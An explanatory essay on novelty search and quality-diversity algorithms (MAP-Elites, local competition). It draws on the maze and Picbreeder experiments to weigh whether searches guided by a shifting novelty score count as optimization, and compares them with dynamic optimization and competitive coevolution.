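# Whether novelty search and quality-diversity search count as optimization

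## How do novelty search and quality-diversity search work?

Novelty search and quality-diversity search are evolutionary algorithms, which search by varying and selecting candidate solutions over many rounds. Novelty search keeps the candidates that behave least like anything it has found before. Quality-diversity search builds a collection of candidates that behave differently from one another and that each perform well compared with others of their kind. Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), and quality-diversity algorithms grew out of it from 2011 onwards. Researchers now use quality-diversity methods in robotics, engineering design and scientific discovery, and to look for failures in large AI models.

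Both kinds take most of their machinery from ordinary evolutionary algorithms. What they change is the rule for deciding which candidates survive.

### An ordinary evolutionary algorithm

Every candidate in an evolutionary algorithm has a genome, a description that the computer can copy and alter. Mouret and Clune (2015) give the standard terms for the rest of the algorithm in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. A fitness function returns a number for how well a candidate performs. Mutation changes a genome at random, and crossover combines parts of two genomes into a new one. Selection picks which candidates reproduce, usually favouring those with high fitness. Their offspring join or replace the population, which is the current set of candidates, and the cycle repeats.

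*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a simulated robot in a maze, and much of the later argument concerns this example. A small neural network, encoded by the genome, steers the robot. The network receives the distances to the nearest obstacles from six rangefinders and the rough location of the goal from four radar sensors, and its outputs turn the robot and push it forward. Each robot drives for a fixed time, and the simulator records where it ends up. For the ordinary version of the search, Lehman and Stanley set the fitness to $f = b_f - d_g$, where $d_g$ is the final distance to the goal and $b_f$ is a constant that keeps the result positive, so robots that stop closer to the goal leave more offspring.

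Here the fitness function acts as an objective function, or objective for short, meaning a function or ranking that specifies which outcomes the search should prefer. This objective is also fixed, because its ranking of every possible robot is set before the run begins and never changes. It can mislead the search by giving a high score to a dead end close to the goal, which is why researchers tried a different approach.

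The rest of the algorithm needs only one number per candidate from the objective, and it doesn't use any information about where that number came from. A programmer can therefore replace the fitness function with another source of numbers and leave everything else unchanged, as Lehman and Stanley did.

### Novelty search

The new number depends on a behavior descriptor, the rule that turns what a candidate does into a point or category. For the maze robot, the descriptor gives its final position, $(x, y)$. The behavior space is the set of all values the descriptor can take, which here is the floor plan of the maze. Two robots that get stuck in the same corner have the same descriptor value, whatever routes they took.

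Novelty search also needs a memory. The archive is a stored set of earlier candidates against which the algorithm compares new ones, and it starts out empty. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give a particularly clean version of the procedure. With their settings for a hard maze, one generation goes like this:

1. The population of 100 robots produces 200 offspring by mutation.
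2. Each robot runs in the maze for 2,000 time steps, and the simulator records its final position.
3. The algorithm pools the population, the offspring and the archive into one reference set.
4. It computes a novelty score for each of the 300 robots in the population and the offspring.
5. It copies some of the offspring into the archive.
6. The 100 robots with the highest novelty scores become the next population.

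The novelty score of a candidate $x$ is its average distance in behavior space to its $k$ nearest neighbors in the reference set:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(\phi(x), \phi(v_i)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the behavior descriptor, $v_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor of $x$, and $k$ is a number the experimenter picks in advance (15 in this maze).

If $k = 3$, a robot that stops in a crowded corner, where its three nearest neighbors are 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores 2. Another robot stops in a side corridor that no robot has entered before. Its nearest neighbors are 20, 25 and 30 units away, so it scores 25 and will almost certainly survive. The score does not depend on where the goal is, and the corridor may well lead away from it. If the corridor robot enters the archive, the next robot to stop one unit away from that spot has neighbors about 1, 20 and 25 units away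 and scores only about 15. After a few more visits, robots that stop in the corridor score as low as those in the corner.

So the same robot's score depends on when the algorithm computes it. In *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) write the score as $\rho(x, \mathcal{A})$, a function of both the candidate $x$ and the archive $\mathcal{A}$.

Implementations differ in which candidates they add to the archive. Lehman and Stanley's original rule adds a candidate if its novelty score exceeds a threshold, $\rho_{min}$. Doncieux and colleagues tested two other rules, one that adds the most novel offspring and one that adds offspring at random. All of these rules are meant to keep the search from cycling. Mouret and Clune explain that if candidates are compared only with the population, it can move to a new region and then back again, because nothing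 records that it has already been there. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) point out in *BR-NS* that the search can also cycle if the archive is too small.

If the user wants a robot that reaches the goal, the program checks whether each robot reaches it and stops when one does. This check doesn't affect which robots are selected.

### Why this is neither exhaustive search nor random sampling

Lehman and Stanley argued in 2008 that novelty search differs from exhaustive search because it rewards only differences in behavior, and there are usually far fewer behaviors than genomes. They evolved networks that control a robot, using an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies). NEAT can keep adding nodes and connections, so the number of possible genomes is unlimited, but every network's robot must stop somewhere on the same floor. Exhaustive search would try every network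 whose robot stops at a given spot. Novelty search gives the first such network a high score and later ones lower and lower scores.

A toy problem from Doncieux and colleagues shows the collapse on paper. A genome consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −5 and 5, and its behavior is the single number

$$\phi(x_1, x_2) = -5 \sin\left(\frac{2\pi x_1}{11 - 1.8\,x_2}\right)$$

Every genome with $x_1 = 0$ has behavior 0, whatever $x_2$ is. At $x_2 = 5$, the wave repeats five times across the range of $x_1$, so most behaviors there each come from ten different genomes.

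The argument depends on the domain limiting which behaviors are possible. Walls limit where a robot can go in a maze, and physics and body shape limit how a walking robot can move. Lehman and Stanley claim only that the number of behaviors is manageable in many practical domains, and novelty search lost most of its advantage when they opened the outer walls of their maze.

Random sampling fails for a different reason. A program can draw genomes at random but not behaviors, because nobody knows in advance which genome produces which behavior. Evenly spread genomes can produce very unevenly spread behaviors. In a hypothetical example from Mouret and Clune, most random genomes land in the middle of the behavior space. Random sampling would then hardly ever reach a corner, while a search that keeps and mutates its outermost finds can get there in small steps. Novelty search is cumulative in the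 same way, because the unusual robots of one generation are the parents of the next. When Lehman and Stanley replaced the novelty score with random numbers and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the success rate on their harder maze fell from 39 of 40 runs to 4 of 40.

Novelty search still resembles random search. In *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space, even though that space cannot be sampled directly.

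Lehman and Stanley add that their search finds behaviors in order from simple to complex. That order comes from NEAT, which starts with small networks and enlarges them, not from the novelty score. Novelty search can also run without enlarging networks, as it did when Doncieux and colleagues used networks of a fixed structure.

### From local competition to MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not reward performing a task well. This hardly matters if the descriptor is closely related to the task, as final position is in a maze, but it matters a great deal otherwise. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved simulated creatures, using height, mass and number of active joints as the descriptor. Novelty search alone typically produced a wide range of bodies, none of which could move around effectively.

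Their remedy, novelty search with local competition, gives each creature a second score. The algorithm already finds a creature's 15 nearest neighbors to compute its novelty, and it now also counts how many of them travel less far than the creature does. A creature that travels farther than 12 of its 15 neighbors scores 12, whether those neighbors are fast quadrupeds or tall, thin creatures that barely move. Selection treats novelty and local competition as separate objectives, along with a third that protects genetic variety. It favors creatures that no other creature dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Lehman and Stanley also ran a version in which all creatures competed on distance traveled, regardless of body type. Over 15 runs each, this global version found the best single traveler, while local competition did better at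 finding a capable creature for each body type.

MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, keeps the local comparison and drops the novelty score. The user chooses a fitness function and a behavior descriptor, then cuts each dimension of the behavior space into intervals, so that the space becomes a grid of cells. After a first batch of random genomes has put some candidates into the grid, Mouret and Clune's default version repeats four steps:

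1. Choose one of the filled cells at random, each with equal probability.
2. Copy the genome of the candidate in that cell and vary it by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Run the offspring, and record its fitness and its behavior descriptor.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the offspring there. If the cell has an occupant, store the offspring only if its fitness is higher, and throw the old occupant away.

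Suppose the maze floor is divided into a 50-by-50 grid, giving 2,500 cells, and fitness is 1,000 minus the length of the robot's route, with no route longer than 1,000 units. Closeness to the goal would be a poor measure of fitness, because robots that stop in the same square are all about equally close to it. If a square holds a robot whose route was 300 units long, that robot's fitness is 700. An offspring that gets there in 250 units has a fitness of 750 and replaces it. Another offspring wanders for 900 units and stops in a square that no robot has reached. Its fitness is only 100, but the algorithm stores it because the square was empty.

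Unlike novelty search, which keeps a population alongside its archive, MAP-Elites uses the archive as its population and draws every parent from it. It also pushes less directly towards new behavior, because it does not seek out sparse regions and simply keeps any candidate that lands in an empty cell. The search still builds on its earlier finds. In an experiment that evolved neural networks to recognize patterns, Mouret and Clune found that most of the stored candidates had parents from nearby in the grid, and that lineages often passed through many different regions before reaching their final cell.

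### Coverage and QD-score

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) group local competition and MAP-Elites into one class of methods, which aim for a collection that is as diverse as possible and whose members each perform as well as possible. Researchers now commonly use two numbers to judge such a collection.

Coverage is how much of the behavior space the archive reaches, measured as the share of cells that hold at least one candidate. Novelty search doesn't use cells, but an experimenter can lay a grid over its results afterwards and measure coverage the same way. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, rather than all cells, because some combinations of features may be physically impossible, such as a robot stopping inside a wall.

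QD-score adds quality. With $t$ cells, and $Q_i$ for the highest fitness in cell $i$,

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

where an empty cell counts as 0. Fitness values must not be negative, or filling a cell could lower the total. If the two robots in the example above were the only ones in the grid, the QD-score would be 750 + 100 = 850, and the coverage 2 cells out of 2,500. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, present the sum as a practical stand-in for an integral: ideally the search would find the best candidate for every single point of the behavior space, and the grid makes that manageable.

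A search can have high coverage and a low QD-score. In one of Pugh, Soros and Stanley's mazes, the grid had 1,024 cells and a perfect QD-score was 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs scored above 950,000. Three runs filled the whole grid but scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of their cells held robots that never got out of the first dead end.

Selecting for diversity does not guarantee high coverage. In a pattern-recognition experiment by Mouret and Clune, MAP-Elites covered the most cells, but random sampling came second, ahead of novelty search with local competition. They could not explain this result and wanted to see it tested over a wider range of settings before relying on it.

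### The question and its three levels

The people who build these procedures use the word "optimization" in incompatible ways. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis call quality-diversity algorithms a branch of optimization, while Pugh, Soros and Stanley consider quality diversity a fundamental departure from it. Lehman and Stanley say in the same sentence that novelty search attempts to maximize a metric and that it has no explicit objective.

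Some of this may come from disagreement about what optimization is, and some from the fact that a search might be optimizing three different things. The first is a single candidate, such as one robot with its final position and score. The second is the population at one moment, such as the 100 robots of the current generation and how they are spread over the floor. The third is the archive, which holds what the search has stored since it began. In novelty search, the population and the archive can differ. A robot can stay in the archive long after its last descendant has dropped out of the population, and the population can drift from one end of the maze to the other while the archive only grows. In MAP-Elites, the population and the archive are the same set, but one can still ask separately about a single occupant and about the whole grid.

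## Why do its inventors say that novelty search has no objective?

Lehman and Stanley use "objective" in a narrow sense when they say that novelty search has none. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) says that an objective in evolutionary computation is usually a point or set of points in the search space, such as the best possible solution. The researcher picks it before the run, and the fitness function measures progress towards it. In the maze, the objective is any network that brings the robot to the goal.

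A novelty score sets no such target, but it ranks robots, so it might still be an objective in the broader sense of a ranking of outcomes. The narrow definition also applies to single candidates, which leaves open whether an archive as a whole could have a fixed objective.

### Deception and stepping stones

The case against objectives in the narrow sense starts from deception, which occurs when improving on an objective leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley's hard maze has dead ends that run towards the goal. A robot stuck in one has high fitness because it is close to the goal in a straight line. A robot that has started along the real route is farther away and has lower fitness, so the search keeps breeding mostly from the robots in the dead ends.

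Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards if you measure progress by how close they are to being free.

They call the intermediate discoveries that lead to a solution its stepping stones, and claim that these usually don't resemble the solution. Their 2015 book, which FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* excerpts at length, gives the example of vacuum tubes, which the first computers needed but nobody developed with computers in mind. The more ambitious the objective, the less it resembles its stepping stones, and the less a fitness function can help identify them. They don't object to modest objectives that are only a step away.

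Some of this follows from how they define deception. In Goldberg's original 1987 definition, a problem is deceptive if combining small building blocks of the genome does not lead to the best solution. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive whenever a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. On that definition, very hard objectives are deceptive almost automatically, whatever made the algorithm fail. The substantive claim is that the fitness function causes the failure, rather than the rest of the algorithm. That can be tested by changing the fitness function and leaving everything else alone.

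They score novelty instead, as a proxy for being a stepping stone. Nobody can tell beforehand which robots will be stepping stones, but a robot that does something new might be one, so the search keeps it and breeds from it. When a two-legged robot is learning to walk, a fitness function based on distance favors the robot that falls the farthest, which probably doesn't help it learn. Novelty search favors any new way of falling. Once the search has found a few of those, a robot can score well only by not falling straight away.

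### The maze and walking experiments

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings but different scores. In the mazes, they also ran a control with random scores, listed here as random selection.

| Experiment | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
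| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs that solved it | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |
| Two-legged walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not reported |

(A later passage in the paper gives the fitness result on the hard maze as 4 of 40, which changes nothing important.)

The medium maze also has dead ends, but selecting for fitness still helps there. It solved the maze in every run, while random selection did so in only about half. Novelty search was about three times faster than fitness, needing an average of 18,274 robot trials instead of 56,334. On the hard maze, selecting for fitness did no better than random selection. This is good evidence that the fitness function caused the failure, because the same algorithm solved the maze in nearly every run when it selected for novelty instead.

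In another variant, Lehman and Stanley used the fitness value itself as the behavior descriptor, so that a robot was novel if its distance from the goal was unlike the distances already found. Both searches then used the same number, so comparing them separates the information a search uses from what the search does with it. Searching for high values solved the hard maze in 4 of 40 runs, while searching for unusual values solved it in 11. That is far below 39, because this descriptor treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it.

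With two of the maze's outer walls removed, a robot could drive into the empty space outside and count as novel by stopping somewhere slightly different, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that is not statistically significant. Lehman and Stanley point out that fitness was not a good alternative here either.

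The walking robot had six powered joint movements and two sensors, which detected whether each foot was touching the ground. It had 15 simulated seconds to get as far as it could. Novelty search compared robots by where their center of mass was at each second. Its best walker covered 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8 meters for the best walker from fitness-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while over 40% of the fitness runs ended with a gait that lasted fewer than four steps. Without a random control, though, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from seeking novelty and how much from no longer rewarding long falls.

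The second 2011 text tests whether the result depends on a hand-made maze. Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes, with shortest routes ranging in length from 10 to 100, and evolved small programs to steer the robots. Each method got ten runs per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than selecting for fitness or selecting at random. All three methods did worse as the routes got longer, though novelty search declined least, and few mazes with a shortest route above 80 were solved reliably by any method. Novelty search is therefore not a dependable way to reach a particular hard objective, as Lehman and Stanley say.

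### Pictures that nobody set out to make

Novelty search grew out of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of offspring. Each picture came from a small neural network that turns the coordinates of a pixel into a color, and an algorithm called NEAT mutated the networks. Users could publish a picture, and anyone could continue breeding from it. According to Stanley's talk slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, over 1,000 users made almost 10,000 pictures in seven years. Nearly all random networks of this kind draw meaningless patterns, but the users found faces, butterflies, a teapot and a skull.

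Stanley bred a picture of a car while trying to breed more alien faces. He started from an alien face that someone else had bred, and over some generations its eyes moved down and became wheels. He would never have picked the alien face if he had been looking for a car, because it doesn't look like one. The picture known as the Skull similarly has ancestors that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish.

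Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these pictures again, this time with each picture set as the target. They kept Picbreeder's software but replaced the user with a fitness function that measured how closely a picture matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations per run.

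| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The original Skull took 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures. Each failed attempt to breed it again went through 4.5 million pictures. Even the successful attempts produced needlessly complex networks. The Crescent's original network had 7 connections, and the new ones averaged 26.

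Woolley and Stanley tested whether the fitness function compared pictures badly. They gave the search the correct network structure for the Simple picture, so that it only had to tune five connection weights, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make the search perform worse, because the Eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye and would get even lower scores.

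A harder problem for the experiment is that Woolley and Stanley picked the targets after Picbreeder had found them. The site only had to produce something interesting, while the new search had to produce the Skull. Even if deception played no part, we would expect the first task to succeed and the second to fail, just as somebody usually wins a lottery although any given ticket almost certainly loses. Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection. They reply that perhaps the real result of Picbreeder is that it keeps producing interesting pictures, and that researchers should judge evolutionary algorithms by this rather than by whether they can hit the same target repeatedly. That seems fair, but it changes the claim. The experiment shows that a search can be good at finding interesting things without being good at finding any particular one. It is weaker evidence that making the Skull the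 objective kept the search from finding it.

The experiment also replaced human judgment with pixel matching, so the fixed target is not the only difference. Woolley and Stanley note that people also find it virtually impossible to re-evolve the Skull from scratch, which suggests that the target matters as well as how the images are judged. They don't report how many attempts people made.

Individual Picbreeder users did have goals. Stanley, for example, wanted alien faces. But Lehman and Stanley claim that these goals never added up to one objective for the whole site.

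### Fractured and unified networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) later showed that a computer can reproduce the Skull as a fixed target after all. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce an error. They rewrote the Skull's network as an ordinary layered one, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to match the color of every pixel. The result looks identical to the original. Training on the network's original, irregular structure failed, so whether a search can reach a fixed target depends a good deal on the search method and the kind of network.

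The two networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder version, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained version, the two halves don't become symmetric until the final layer, and changing a weight smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation, because the network encodes one regularity several times in disconnected pieces and things that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

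The difference has practical effects. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained both kinds of network to produce a variation of one part of a picture and then the original again, and checked what happened to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks lost substantially less of the rest when the variation suited the way they were organized.

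Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to be most likely when a method optimizes for a single fixed objective, but they do not settle on a cause. The two kinds of network they compare differ in more than whether they had a fixed objective. NEAT grew its networks from small ones, with people choosing the parents, while gradient descent kept a fixed structure and was guided by an error measure. None of the networks came from novelty search.

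In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include Lehman and Stanley, give a further reason for caution. They trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly while a second network learned to reconstruct the first one's internal activity. To reduce the side effects of optimizing only for the picture, they also optimized the first network to keep its activity easy to reconstruct. Its internals came out visibly more regular, even though the butterfly was a fixed target throughout. Sheppard and colleagues write that an open-ended search like Picbreeder may not be necessary for good representations.

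### The reply to "novelty is just another objective"

Critics objected early that novelty is itself an objective. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the researcher wants the search to go, whereas novelty favors no particular part of the search space. What counts as novel depends on what the search has already found, changes constantly, and has little to do with what the experimenter wants. Their 2015 book makes the same point, that what counts as better keeps changing when a search rewards novelty.

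They also argue that scientific language should help draw distinctions, though they accept that people will go on debating what "objective" means. In their view, calling both scores objectives hides a real difference, and they suspect this habit is one reason researchers paid so little attention to searches like theirs.

The difference is real, and the hard maze shows that it matters. But the reply only establishes that novelty is not an objective of the narrow kind. The search could still be aiming for high novelty scores, and elsewhere Lehman and Stanley say that it is. *Abandoning Objectives* describes a search with "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors". They explain that novelty search is not a random walk because it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and they report that NEAT solves the hard maze almost every time "when finding novel behavior is the objective". One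 of Stanley's slides says "No final objective" and the next says "No objective", but the evidence supports only the first.

### What follows from ignoring the task

The experiments show that a search can solve a task better by ignoring the task's objective, but this doesn't imply that the search optimizes nothing. Both versions of NEAT scored every robot and bred from the highest scorers, and only what the score measured changed. The random control is the closest thing in these experiments to a search that optimizes nothing. If novelty search also optimized nothing, it should have done about as badly on the hard maze. It succeeded 39 times and the random control 4 times, which is evidence that selecting for high novelty scores greatly improved its results.

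A person who uses novelty search may still have an objective, even though the rule for choosing parents ignores it. Someone who wants the maze solved, and knows that distance to the goal is a misleading guide, has a good reason to choose novelty search. Lehman and Stanley would resist reducing their work to this use, since they warn readers not to treat novelty search as a "better" method of reaching objectives. They value it more for finding things that nobody asked for.

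Picbreeder supports the same distinction. Lehman and Stanley's 2026 paper attributes the site's well-organized networks to selection for networks whose mutations gave varied and meaningful pictures that people liked. So Picbreeder had no fixed target picture, but it still selected steadily for networks that mutated in this way, and it ended up producing them.

Lehman and Stanley's favorite parallel is natural evolution, which they argue has no final organism as its goal. Stanley said on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 086 Ken Stanley*) that "there wouldn't be humans if humans were the objective". They also argue against treating reproduction as evolution's objective, because large, complex animals reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so most of what people call progress in evolution would be a step backwards by that measure.

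Yet in the same text, the inventors say that evolution explores many ways of life while optimizing reproduction, which has little to do with what makes its discoveries interesting. So by their account, a process can optimize something and still have no objective in their sense. If novelty search resembles evolution in this respect, it optimizes the novelty score as evolution optimizes reproduction, and the robot that solves the maze is a by-product, as humans and birds are of evolution.

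In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley suggest a second reading of evolution that avoids this conclusion. They treat reproduction as a minimal criterion, a test that every lineage has to pass but gains nothing by exceeding. Evolution would then drift among all the ways of passing, without needing to maximize anything. That may well describe a good part of evolution, but it doesn't describe the novelty search of the 2011 experiments, which had no such test and gave more offspring to robots with higher novelty scores. Lehman and Stanley themselves note that evolution gathers new forms passively, while novelty search explicitly rewards them.

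## Is a novelty score that shifts with the archive still an objective?

Liu and colleagues define the goal of pure novelty search as collecting novel solutions by maximizing the novelty score. Each round of selection maximizes that score, but the archive then grows, so the next round maximizes a slightly different function.

### Two choices that no fixed ranking can produce

Suppose that a behavior is a single number and that $k = 1$, so a candidate's novelty score is its distance to the nearest behavior in the archive. The archive holds 0 and 1, and two candidates compete, one at 4 and one at −2. The candidate at 4 wins with a score of 3 to 2 and enters the archive. If another candidate at 4 then competes with one at −2, it scores 0 and loses to the candidate at −2, which still scores 2.

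| Archive | Score at 4 | Score at −2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

No fixed ranking of behaviors gives both results, because it would have to put 4 above −2 and also −2 above 4. But a fixed function of the behavior $b$ and the archive $A$ does:

$$\rho(b, A) = \min_{a \in A} |b - a|$$

The formula for the novelty score stays the same throughout the run, and only the archive it uses changes. The score is therefore an objective in the broad sense, because it specifies which outcomes the search should prefer at each step. But it is not a fixed objective in the sense of a constant ranking of behaviors, and Lehman and Stanley are right that it favors no particular behavior throughout.

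Adding entries to the archive can lower a candidate's novelty score but can't raise it, because a new entry may give the candidate a closer neighbor but can't move its existing neighbors farther away. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025), which uses novelty search to find collective behaviors of robots, calls the objective non-stationary for this reason. A score can rise again only if something leaves the set the candidate is compared with. This can happen if the archive has a size limit, or if the score also counts the current population and the population moves elsewhere.

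Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, have the same problem. A common bonus for entering a state is $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits so far and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first, but an agent that can't see the visit counts has no way to tell why the reward changed. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, added the counts to what the agent observes, which makes the bonus a fixed function of its observations. Agents trained this way explored better, even though they had a larger set of states to learn about. Novelty search doesn't need this change, even though the robots never see the archive, because the selection rule chooses the survivors and computes every score directly from the archive.

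### Objectives that move for other reasons

Researchers in dynamic optimization work on problems whose best solution moves during the search, and they still call this optimization. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Act*, measure success by the offline error:

$$E_{\text{off}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\Big(f^{(\tau)}(x^{\text{best},\tau}) - f^{(\tau)}(x^{*,\tau})\Big)$$

Here lower values of $f$ are better, $T$ is the number of evaluations, $x^{\text{best},\tau}$ is the best solution found by evaluation $\tau$, and $x^{*,\tau}$ is the best possible solution at that moment. If a search is 4, 2 and 0 away from the best possible value after its first three evaluations, and the optimum then moves and leaves it 6 away after the fourth, the offline error is the average of these distances, 3. By this measure, progress means staying close to the optimum as it moves.

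If behaviors can only lie between −2 and 4, the novelty search in the example has zero error by this measure at both choices. The most novel behavior available was 4 at the first choice and −2 at the second.

In many dynamic problems, though, outside changes move the optimum regardless of what the search does, while in novelty search a behavior stops being the optimum because the search has found it. Novelty search most resembles problems with what Zheng, Chen and Yao (2020), in *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms on Fitness Function with Time-linkage Property*, call time-linkage, where the value of a solution also depends on earlier solutions. For example, a delivery company's routes today affect the quality of its service and therefore which orders it gets tomorrow.

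Zheng and colleagues study a toy problem of this kind, in which a solution is a string of $n$ zeros and ones:

$$f(x^{t-1}, x^t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^t - n\,x_1^{t-1}$$

Each 1 in the current string adds a point to its score, but a 1 in first place subtracts $n$ points from the next string's score. Suppose $n = 5$, the previous string began with 0, and the current one begins with 1 and has three 1s. It scores 3. Any successor scores at most 5 − 5 = 0, so a search that accepts only equal or better scores rejects them all and never reaches the best possible score of 5. Zheng and colleagues proved that when $n$ is large, two simple algorithms that keep one solution at a time almost certainly miss the optimum, while an algorithm that keeps a large enough population almost certainly finds it.

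A search can pick the better option at every step and still do badly over the whole run. Novelty search scores each candidate against the current archive and ignores how storing that candidate will affect later scores. It therefore maximizes novelty in each round of selection, but this doesn't show whether the run as a whole maximizes anything, such as some property of the entire archive.

### What counts as progress in coevolution

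In competitive coevolution, two populations such as predators and prey evolve against each other, and each one's objective changes because its opponents change. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain how this can lead to a cycle. The predators use strategy A, which works against the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which works against A, and the predators respond with D, which works against C. But B works against D, so the prey go back to B and the predators go back to A, even though every switch was an improvement against the current opponent.

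Fitness alone can't reveal whether this is happening. If it stays level, both populations may have stopped improving, or both may be improving equally fast. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) therefore separates three kinds of progress:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, which researchers estimate with opponents from independent runs.

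An archive of past champions helps with historical progress, because new candidates have to compete against old opponents. Simione and Nolfi point out that it doesn't guarantee global progress, since candidates can specialize in beating the opponents in the archive.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured both cycling and generality in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model proposed changes to programs and MAP-Elites selected among them, with fitness measured against champions of earlier rounds. They counted a cycle whenever program a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. There were 77% fewer cycles when new programs faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one. Although the objective changed every round, over 96 runs the champions became better on average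 at beating or tying with a fixed set of 317 human-written programs that were not used in selection.

Coevolution researchers can run such tests because they have a fixed standard in mind, separate from the changing score. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) distinguishes "subjective" fitness, which depends on the current opponents, from "objective" fitness, which is a candidate's absolute quality. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) describes cycling as a mismatch between how the two kinds of fitness rank candidates.

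Novelty search does not score candidates on an absolute scale. The behavior 4 can be more or less novel than −2, depending on the archive, but neither is really better. Novelty search can make local progress by finding candidates that are novel now, but its late candidates are in no sense better than its early ones. Anything that accumulates must be in the archive or be a side effect, such as a robot that solves the maze.

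### Cycling and backtracking

Without an archive, novelty search can cycle through the same regions, because a region becomes novel again once the population has left it. This risk doesn't always matter in practice. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, tested novelty search in six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each setting. Without an archive and with $k = 5$, its success rate did not differ significantly from the best results with an archive. Performance without an archive dropped sharply for large $k$, and was worst when the score averaged the distance to the entire population.

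In 2021, Salehi and colleagues proposed a way to detect cycling. They recompute the average novelty of generation $i$'s population at a later generation $j$ and call the result $Q(i, j)$. If the search keeps a record of where it has been, $Q(i, j)$ should fall below its original value $Q(i, i)$ and stay low. One of their measures, $\eta$, averages the ratio $Q(i, j)/Q(i, i)$ over later generations and should be below 1. Another, $\kappa$, counts how often an old population's novelty is clearly higher after reaching its lowest point.

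Salehi and colleagues found no cycling in 20 runs of the deceptive maze, with up to 10,000 robots in the archive. They also tested a simulated four-legged "ant" in a larger maze, with a descriptor of 16 points along its path (32 numbers). Here old behaviors did become novel again. With archive limits of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, their novelty first fell and then rose, in one case above its original level. $\eta$ stayed below 1, but $\kappa$ was high, and larger archives seemed to help. The archive gained ten entries per generation, so the smallest one was full after about 200 generations and the search then began discarding entries. This is weaker evidence than the maze result because each setting was run only three times and selection also rewarded the ant for reaching three areas.

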